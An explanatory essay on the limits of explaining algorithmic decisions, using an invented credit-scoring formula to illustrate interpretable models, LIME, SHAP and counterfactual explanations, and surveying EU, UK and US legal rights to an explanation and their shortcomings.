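# The limits of explaining algorithmic decisions as a route to fairness and accountability

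## What is an explanation of an algorithmic decision?

Banks, employers and welfare offices now leave many decisions about people partly or wholly to software. An explanation of an algorithmic decision describes how the software reached its result about one person, or how it reaches its results in general. European and American law requires lenders to give such explanations in many cases, and people who want fairer algorithms have placed much hope in them.

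"Explanation" can mean quite different things. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found no commonly agreed definition. US financial regulators define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". Under the OECD's AI principles, the people affected should get easy-to-understand information that lets them grasp how the outcome came about. A page of equations could satisfy the US definition but not the OECD's principles if the people affected couldn't understand it.

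### How a scoring model works

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the lender predicts it using records of past loans, called the training data. Each record contains features, which are facts about the borrower such as income, and a label, which is the outcome the lender wants to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning procedure then searches for the rule that best predicts the labels from the features. This rule, called the model, turns a new applicant's features into a score, and the lender approves everyone whose score reaches a threshold.

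The lender chooses the threshold. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that such predictions are never perfect, so a lender that acts on them accepts that it will refuse some people who would have repaid and approve some who will default. How many of each error to tolerate is an ethical decision that data cannot settle. The score itself describes people with similar records. The German credit bureau SCHUFA says its older industry scores place each consumer in a statistical group whose members had similar data in the past.

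Take an invented lender with a very simple model:

score = 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3 × missed payments − 1 × address changes

The lender approves applicants who score 1 or more. The average applicant earns €3,000 a month, has missed one payment and has moved once, which gives a score of 6 − 3 − 1 = 2. Another applicant earns €2,000 a month, has missed one payment and has moved three times. Their score is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, so the lender refuses them.

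### Interpretable models

The most direct explanation of this refusal is the formula. Anyone who can multiply can check the result, and the explanation is the model itself. A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no single definition of interpretability can fit every field, but that for tables of data it often means using few features, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anybody to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Even the invented lender's simple formula would be a black box if the lender refused to publish it.

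SCHUFA introduced a real score of this kind in 2026. It adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999, and Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reported that consumers can calculate it themselves. One criterion closely resembles the address changes in the example. SCHUFA gives no points to someone who moved in less than seven months ago, 63 in the tenth year at the same address and 94 after twenty years, so this one fact can shift a score by about a tenth of the scale. SCHUFA said that around a quarter of the companies that had bought its old industry scores were using the new one, and the transition period runs to the end of 2028.

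Lenders who use less readable models mostly do so for accuracy. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) note that the most accurate models for large datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less readable, at least where the data come in tables with meaningful columns. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and readable models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions. In criminal justice, Rudin reports, a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs that American courts use. Companies that charge for each prediction also have a commercial reason to avoid models simple enough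 for customers to apply themselves.

Rudin's argument is strongest for data such as credit files, which are tables with meaningful columns. But it rests on experience with particular datasets, which does not guarantee the same result on a new one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow a bank to use a complex model that performs better, provided the bank adds adequate safeguards. SCHUFA's points table shows that a credit bureau can sell a readable score, but not whether the bureau gave up accuracy to make it readable.

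### Feature attributions

If a model is a black box, a separate method has to produce the explanation after the model is built. The most common form of this post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the credit or blame for an output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that needs only to run the model, not to access its inner workings. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, here applicants with somewhat different incomes, payment records and address histories, and collects the model's output for each. It then fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum of a few features, to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real applicant. The weights of the simple model are the explanation. For the invented lender, LIME would recover the weights 2, −3 and −1 exactly, because the lender's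 model is already a weighted sum. With a complicated model, the weights describe its behaviour only for cases close to that applicant, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even there.

They also show that such a list of weights can expose a flaw in a classifier. They trained one to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on messages it had not been trained on. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to the dataset, which its accuracy did not reveal. The explanation helps a developer, who can repair the data.

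Shapley values come from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up to work. To pay each employee a fair share, work out how much the profit rises when that employee joins those already there, and average this over every order in which the staff could arrive. For a model, the features take the place of the employees and the score takes the place of the profit:

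$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *D* is the set of all features, *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before feature *i*. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature and exceeds a billion at thirty, so in practice software estimates the values.

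A model cannot run with its income field missing, so the method replaces an absent feature with a substitute value, called a baseline. If the baseline is the average applicant, the calculation starts from the average score of 2 and puts in the refused applicant's features one by one. Lowering income from 3 to 2 takes the score to 0. Missed payments are the same for both applicants, so the score stays at 0. Raising address changes from 1 to 3 takes it to −2. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum like this one, and Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut in which a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

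| Feature | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Attribution against the average | Attribution against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (€ thousand) | 3 | 2 | −2 | +4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Address changes | 1 | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| Score, or sum of attributions | 2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |

The attributions add up to −4, the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. Missed payments get an attribution of zero because this applicant has one, the same number as the average applicant. That missed payment still hurts the applicant, because without it the score would be 1 and the lender would approve.

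The last column uses a different baseline, an imaginary person with no income, no missed payments and no moves. The model and the applicant are the same, but income now counts in the applicant's favour. Chen and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline heavily influences the result and that it can be unclear how to choose one. In one of their examples, being male gets an attribution of 0 or −10 depending only on whether the programmer coded men as 0 or 1.

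The order in which features are added matters when they interact. Suppose the lender deducted two more points from anyone who both earns less than €2,500 and has moved more than twice. The refused applicant would then score −4. Whichever of the two features is added last triggers the extra deduction, so income accounts for −2 in some orders and −4 in others, and the same holds for address changes. The Shapley method averages over the orders and gives each feature −3.

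Lundberg and Lee, who call their version SHAP, proved that this averaging is the only way to give each feature a number so that the numbers sum to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof does not specify how to fill in for an absent feature, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes the competing versions that result. The invented lender is an easy case. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) points out that SHAP values behave as a reader would hope when each feature adds its own amount regardless of the others. Few complex models work this way, and for those that do not, an attribution can misdescribe what the model does.

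### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, without giving weights or shares. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The lender need not disclose how the model works, so it can protect its trade secrets, and the applicant does not have to follow the mathematics.

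In the running example, the lender would approve the refused applicant if their income were €3,500 and everything else stayed the same, since 7 − 3 − 3 = 1. It would also approve them if they had no address changes and everything else stayed the same, since 4 − 3 − 0 = 1. Both statements are true, and neither is more the real reason for the refusal than the other. An income of €3,000 together with two address changes would also lead to approval.

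Wachter and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest change that reverses the outcome. Comparing a change in euros with a house move requires a common measure, which the model does not contain, so somebody has to choose one. Wachter and colleagues therefore think that several varied counterfactuals will often help more than the single nearest one, and that the choice of counterfactuals should take account of what a person can alter.

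A counterfactual also holds only if everything else stays the same, and people's circumstances change. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant whom a bank advises to raise an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Saving the money takes two years, so when the applicant reapplies, the model's inputs include a different age as well as a higher balance.

### One decision or the whole system

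The attributions and counterfactuals above are local explanations, because each concerns one applicant. A global explanation describes the whole system and is the same for everybody. For the invented lender, it might include the fact that a missed payment lowers the score as much as €1,500 of monthly income raises it, the threshold of 1, and the share of approved borrowers who default. With a complex model, analysts can build a global picture from many local explanations, as Chen and colleagues and Ribeiro and colleagues propose.

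A global explanation and an explanation of a single decision cannot replace each other. Missed payments have the largest weight in the lender's formula, so a global explanation would rank them first. But they account for none of the difference between the refused applicant's score and the average.

### What the recipient wants it for

An applicant may simply want to understand their credit score, which can mean knowing how it was calculated or why a fact such as a recent move should count at all. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, gives a statistical reason for counting this, which is that people who have recently moved run into payment difficulties more often. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), quotes a consumer who asks what a flat has to do with anyone's finances. (The federation picked out striking complaints from its advice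 centres, so they don't show how common this reaction is.) *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) builds a theory on the difference between these two questions and argues that a borrower needs a justification, with reasons that hold up by legal and social norms, more than a description of the model's internal logic.

Other applicants want the loan and seek recourse, which means changing their own circumstances to get a different decision. They need to know of a change that they can make and that the lender will still reward when they reapply. Górski's example is that a person can cancel some credit cards but cannot become younger. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that recourse assumes the refusal was correct. The applicant would not have repaid the loan as things stood, and aims to change both that fact and the decision.

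Contestability is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Suppose the missed payment on the refused applicant's file belongs to someone with the same name. The correct score is then 1, so the lender should have approved the application under its own rule. To win, the applicant has to know that the entry is there, prove that it is false, and show that correcting it changes the outcome. Someone whose file is accurate could still contest the refusal with evidence that the model did not receive, such as a guarantee from an employer.

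Discrimination takes two legal forms, which require different proof. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Proving it requires evidence that links the characteristic to the decision. For example, a model might take sex as an input, or a lender might add address changes as an input because it knows they will screen out an ethnic minority. Address changes are then a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for another, and the proof depends on what the lender knew and intended.

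Disparate impact occurs when a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intended it. Suppose members of one ethnic group rent more and so move more often. The hypothetical lender's formula, which penalises address changes, will give them lower scores even though it does not use ethnicity. Anyone trying to show disparate impact has to compare approval rates across groups, which requires records of many applicants and the group each belongs to. The lender also needs evidence for its defence, mainly on whether address changes predict default.

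Accountability is a decision-maker's duty to answer to someone who can judge its conduct and impose consequences, and it extends beyond any single complaint. A court or supervisor holding a lender to account needs to know who chose the label, the features and the threshold, what tests the lender ran before using the model, and how it responded when problems came to light. International guidance for insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, therefore expects auditors and supervisors to need fuller technical information than policyholders do.

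## Why do regulators ask for explanations, and what does the law now require?

Courts and officials had to give reasons for their decisions long before anyone scored people by computer. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not stop a person's welfare payments without first telling them why and hearing their answer. The official who decides must also state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. These guarantees, which American lawyers call due process, let claimants respond to the grounds for a decision and make it harder for officials to decide on a whim.

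Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that people in liberal democracies have grown used to standard procedures and appeals in education, welfare, work and health, because human decision-makers make mistakes and are sometimes unfair. Much of the case for explaining algorithmic decisions extends these safeguards to software. Douglas reads the European rules as an attempt to protect the fairness of automated decisions in the same way.

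The legal scholars Selbst and Powles (2017) propose in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that an explanation must at least enable people to use their other rights under data protection and human rights law. For example, a refused applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payment may have a right to contest the refusal, but they can hardly use it if nobody tells them that missed payments affected the decision.

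*Binary Governance* (Kaminski, 2019) describes a separate objection based on dignity, that an automated decision treats somebody as an interchangeable member of a group and gives them no say. This objection can apply even to an accurate refusal, so an explanation and a hearing may have value even when they don't change the outcome. Kaminski adds that decisions with power over people need a legitimate justification, which nobody can check while the grounds are secret. But Kaminski thinks individual rights do too little on their own to find errors and bias across a whole system, and wants regulators to oversee the companies as well.

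Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's own interests to the people who decide and to pursue them within an institution. This requires planning ahead, as when someone who knows that a recent move lowers a credit score applies for a mortgage before moving. It also requires looking back at how the rules were applied, in order to correct a mistake or hold somebody responsible for it. The argument is strongest where people cannot go elsewhere, and hardly anyone can avoid a credit bureau or the only office that pays housing benefit. An explanation narrows the gap between how much these institutions know about the people they assess and how little those people usually know about the rules.

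What an explanation should include depends on which of these reasons one takes most seriously. A person planning ahead needs to know the general rules in advance, while a person contesting a refusal needs to know what counted in their own case. Someone who feels reduced to a number may care more about talking to a human being who can change the result than about either kind of information.

### From refusal letters to data protection

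The United States began requiring explanations early, but only for credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion and other characteristics, and gave rejected applicants a right to the specific reasons. The Senate committee behind the change expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their decisions. It also wanted applicants to learn why their credit was weak, for example because they had only lived in the area for a short time, and to be able to correct any mistakes.

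Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Its official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. One method it suggests for choosing the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, which is very close to a feature attribution measured against the average.

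For the invented lender, this method selects income and address changes and omits the missed payment, as the attribution did. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Under the commentary, for example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason and does not have to say "too short a period of residence".

European law instead began by regulating automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rules to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of somebody's behaviour solely on automated processing. The law also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when others used the results against them. In 1995, EU Directive 95/46/EC extended both ideas across the Union. Its Article 15 created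 a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, and its Article 12 created a right to know the "logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept both rights.

The two traditions therefore cover different cases. The American duty applies when a lender refuses credit, whether the decision came from a loan officer's hunch or a neural network. The GDPR's duty applies only if the decision is automated enough, but it covers hiring and welfare as well as credit.

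Transparency later became the most popular principle in AI ethics. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents from companies, public bodies and other organisations and found transparency in 73 of them, followed by justice and fairness in 68. This is good evidence of what people who write guidelines agree on, at least in name, but little evidence of what the law requires. The guidelines were not legally binding, and the survey counted general disclosure and communication as transparency, along with explainability, so a document could count without calling for anyone to explain a decision to the person affected. Lawmakers adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and 88% of the documents appeared after that year, so this consensus cannot account for the regulation.

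### The main duties

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, by any method | The specific main reasons | 1970s |
| EU GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest | 25 May 2018 |
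| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest | 5 February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions that use the output of a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but perhaps not for existing systems |
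| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, and a review | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about platform workers that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation, in serious cases in writing | 2 December 2026, through national law |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Significant decisions in which software replaces human judgement | The purpose, the logic and the outcome | 1 January 2027 |

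### The GDPR and credit scores

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without human involvement as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful to take a decision out of Article 22, so having an employee confirm every score is not enough.

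An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. As Rijo notes, stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

Article 22 does not mention an explanation. Articles 13 to 15 require an organisation to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences. The organisation must volunteer this information under Articles 13 and 14, and people can request it under Article 15(1)(h), including after a decision.

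For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that it did not. Only the preamble, which is not binding, mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and they read Articles 13 to 15 as requiring only a general account of how the system works. Selbst and Powles replied that meaningful information about the logic of a decision is an explanation, whatever it is called.

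The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since taken a position much closer to that of Selbst and Powles, in two cases about credit scores. In the first, a woman was refused a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, and asked the bureau about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information to lenders.

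On 7 December 2023 the Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank or other recipient "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the duty to explain might have applied to nobody who could fulfil it, because the bureau would have said that the bank decides, and the bank would have said that it doesn't know the formula. If a bureau calculated the invented lender's score and the lender refused everyone below 1, the bureau would be making the decision under Article 22 and would owe the applicant the information. The case is harder if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence, because the Court's test depends on how strongly the officer relies on the score.

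In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, found their credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had failed to provide meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, or at least to explain adequately why it could not. That decision was final, but the court that had to enforce it did not know exactly what the agency must disclose. The Vienna Administrative Court referred the question to the CJEU in February 2022, and the CJEU answered it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

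According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard, because an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

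This suggestion closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The invented lender might tell the refused applicant that it used their income, missed payments and address changes, that the last two lower the score, and that it would have approved them on an income of €3,500. The Court offered the counterfactual as one suitable form of explanation but did not require it. A lender that gave only the counterfactual about income would leave out the other data it used, which the applicant is entitled to know about.

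The Court also limited the trade-secret defence that SCHUFA had used. An organisation that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

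### The Consumer Credit Directive

Lenders in the EU now have a further duty that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. According to the text reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". It therefore covers cases where a loan officer consults a score and then decides personally, regardless of how much the officer relied on the score.

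The borrower can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give the lender their own view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision. The European Parliament summarises these entitlements as a right to human intervention. The explanation is therefore part of a procedure that lets the borrower respond, much as in the due process tradition.

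A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and explain how to contest the decision. It has to give the fuller explanation only to applicants who ask for it. If the rejection is based on a search of a credit database, the lender must also tell the applicant, free of charge, the name of the database, the result of the search and the categories of data it considered. This could be the most useful disclosure for an applicant whose file contains somebody else's missed payment, because it identifies the database that holds the error.

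Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass laws implementing the directive and had to apply them from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported. Because a directive binds states and not private lenders, borrowers depend on their own country's legislation. Germany's new credit law applies from 20 November 2026 and also covers small loans and buy-now-pay-later deals, according to the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*. Spain fell behind, and Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that Brussels had given it two months to adapt its rules.

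### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, mostly places duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and on deployers, which use them. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) call the right to an explanation in Article 86 the Act's only true right for the people affected. The European Parliament proposed it in June 2023. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position had contained anything like it.

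Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for selecting job applicants, allocating work, admitting students, granting public benefits, scoring credit and pricing life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then owes that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

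Article 86 reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers decisions taken by a human. How much further is unclear. The Act's preamble refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner would include any use that can substantially influence the result. They reason that the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling had already widened Article 22 so much that Article 86 would add nothing if read more narrowly, and that courts should not assume lawmakers passed a rule without effect. They also argue that a deployer cannot avoid the duty by saying it gave a high-risk system only a minor role in the particular case.

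Credit may fall outside Article 86 even though credit scoring is on the list, because the article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that borrowers must therefore rely on the Consumer Credit Directive. That is plausible for the explanation of the credit assessment, but the words "to the extent" leave room to argue that a borrower can still use Article 86 for anything the directive does not cover, such as the other main elements of the lender's decision.

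Article 86 has been in force since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed the Act's main high-risk duties in July 2026. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amendment doesn't change it or give it a new date, so the Act's general date still applies.

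Another provision may nevertheless mean that it applies to few systems for now. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system entered the market or service before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts a company that has screened job applicants with the same software since 2025 from having to explain its decisions under the Act, even after December 2027, unless the software's design changes significantly. Public authorities would have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

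The exemption could be read more narrowly. According to the amendment's preamble, it is meant to allow existing systems to be sold without new requirements or certification, and explaining a decision to an applicant requires no change to a system's design. Deployers can respond that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed parts, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III by name, so a court could probably identify the systems it covers without those rules. But a rejected job applicant who invokes Article 86 today can expect the employer to raise both the exemption and the postponement.

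The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives people who work through platforms a broader right to an explanation, which covers decisions that an automated system takes or merely supports. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. A platform that suspends a worker's account or refuses to pay them must give its reasons in writing. Drivers could already invoke the GDPR against purely automated decisions, and Uber was fined €825 million under Article 22.

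### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. EU law restricts significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas British law now allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. These include telling people about the decision and letting them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British law keeps stricter limits for sensitive data.

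A refused borrower in London can therefore still ask for much the same things as one in Vienna. The main change is that the lender no longer has to show that a contract, a law or the borrower's consent permits the automation. British courts may consider the CJEU's two credit-scoring rulings but do not have to follow them, because both came after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

In the United States, lenders must give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issued two circulars on how this duty applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a model so opaque that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on its sample list of reasons if that item did not describe the real one. The bureau withdrew both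 circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the duty to give reasons still stands.

The circulars only interpreted existing law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and under Regulation B's commentary those reasons should still accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Lenders with opaque models no longer have a clear warning from their regulator, but they must still comply. Employers have no general duty under federal law to tell job applicants why they were rejected.

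Some states are starting to fill this gap. Colorado's SB 26-189, a law on automated decisions, is due to take effect in January 2027. California's privacy regulator finalised rules in July 2025, and their duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. These duties cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, education, health care and lending, if software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. People can ask what the business used the system for, how the system processed their information to produce its output, and what the outcome was for them. A business may leave its trade secrets out of the answer, whereas in the EU it would have to submit them to an authority or a court.

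## Where do legal rights to an explanation fall short?

The GDPR entitles people to an explanation only if a decision about them was solely automated, and they can rarely tell whether it was. In a 2021 case that drivers brought against Uber in Amsterdam, the company said that its staff had taken part in deactivating their accounts, and the drivers did not contest this. *The Ola Uber judgments* (EU Law Analysis, 2021) reports that the court therefore found no fully automated decision and denied the drivers information about the algorithm. In a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court did order an explanation, the first time any court had done so under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

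The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the Uber ruling in April 2023. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the appeal court found that Uber's human reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", so the drivers had a right to an explanation. But the non-profit Worker Info Exchange had to bring an appeal to challenge Uber's account of its own procedures.

Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply where other EU law provides the same right, so on Górski's reading the Consumer Credit Directive governs credit decisions instead. Borrowers lose little, since the directive also covers decisions that are only partly automated. Górski worries more about the explanations borrowers will get, because the directive does not define the "logic" of the processing. A lender might offer anything from a bare notice that it used AI to a page of formulas. Since the directive borrows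 much of its wording from the GDPR, courts will probably apply the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling to it and reject both extremes.

For decisions outside credit, lawyers disagree about how much Article 86 adds to the GDPR. *Right to explanation*, a post on a legal blog, gives the GDPR priority and sees no significant difference in scope between the two laws. *Déjà vu*, an article comparing them, concludes that Article 86 complements the GDPR's protection. An employer might try to exploit this uncertainty by telling a rejected applicant that the GDPR does not apply because a human made the decision, and that Article 86 does not apply because the GDPR takes priority. These defences contradict each other, because the GDPR cannot displace the right in Article 86 if it gives this applicant no right to an explanation.

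### Trade secrets

Since *Dun & Bradstreet*, a company that claims a trade secret must let a court or data protection authority decide how much to release. Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) notes that the same procedure applies to information that includes another person's personal data.

This procedure takes time. An organisation normally has one month to answer a request, or three if the request is complex. If it then claims secrecy, the applicant must also wait for the authority or court. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, points out that these institutions are already overwhelmed by their other GDPR duties, which gives companies an easy way to "delay, delay, delay". After the case of the Austrian customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract was referred to the CJEU, it took more than three years for a court to set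 a deadline for providing the information. Much of that time went on a legal question that the CJEU has now answered, so later claimants should wait less. But even a wait of several months can make an explanation useless to someone who needs a loan to buy a particular flat.

Applicants usually receive a summary. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. Drawing on that study, Górski reports that companies generally have to disclose the categories of data, the main factors and the role of automation, but not their source code or exact parameters. Applicants cannot demand enough detail to recalculate their own scores.

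Under this standard, the invented lender would have to reveal that it counts income, missed payments and address changes, but it probably wouldn't have to disclose the weights of 2, −3 and −1. Applicants who also see the data held about them could discover that a missed payment belongs to someone else. But they could not check the lender's arithmetic, or judge whether three moves should lower a score by as much as €1,500 of monthly income raises it.

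Górski doubts that source code or weights would help most applicants. But they could help an expert working for a consumer organisation, which is why Metikoš criticises the CJEU for leaving the mathematical formula out of what people can demand. According to Metikoš, the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but "not a right to an accurate explanation". The company chooses and writes the explanation itself, although it has an interest in not being held responsible, and without the formula outsiders have little to check the explanation against.

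Regulators and courts have set some limits on secrecy. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court held in 2023 that trade secrets do not justify withholding information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes draft guidance that the Dutch data protection authority issued in April 2026. The draft would let a company shorten an explanation to protect a genuine secret, or to prevent people from gaming the system if it can demonstrate a concrete risk of this. The company could not refuse to explain altogether, and it would have to tell the person that it had left something out, why, and where to complain. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, would let trade secrets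 justify a refusal only in exceptional cases, because the weighing that the CJEU prescribed could hinder accountability.

### The transparency fallacy

Even people who receive a prompt and full explanation must still do most of the work of protecting themselves. Before the GDPR took effect, Edwards and Veale warned in *Slave to the Algorithm* that the search for a right to an explanation might distract from better remedies or encourage a "transparency fallacy", roughly the belief that people can protect themselves from a system once they can find out how it works. They compare it to online consent, where people click to accept terms they have not read and the company can then claim that they agreed. An explanation could become the same kind of formality.

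Edwards and Veale add that data protection law gives rights to individuals, but algorithms typically cause harm through the way they classify groups. A tenant who learns that address changes lowered their score does not learn how the rule affects tenants in general. Edwards and Veale would therefore put less effort into individual rights and more into building better systems from the start. They would also have regulators and campaigning organisations examine whole systems for accuracy and bias.

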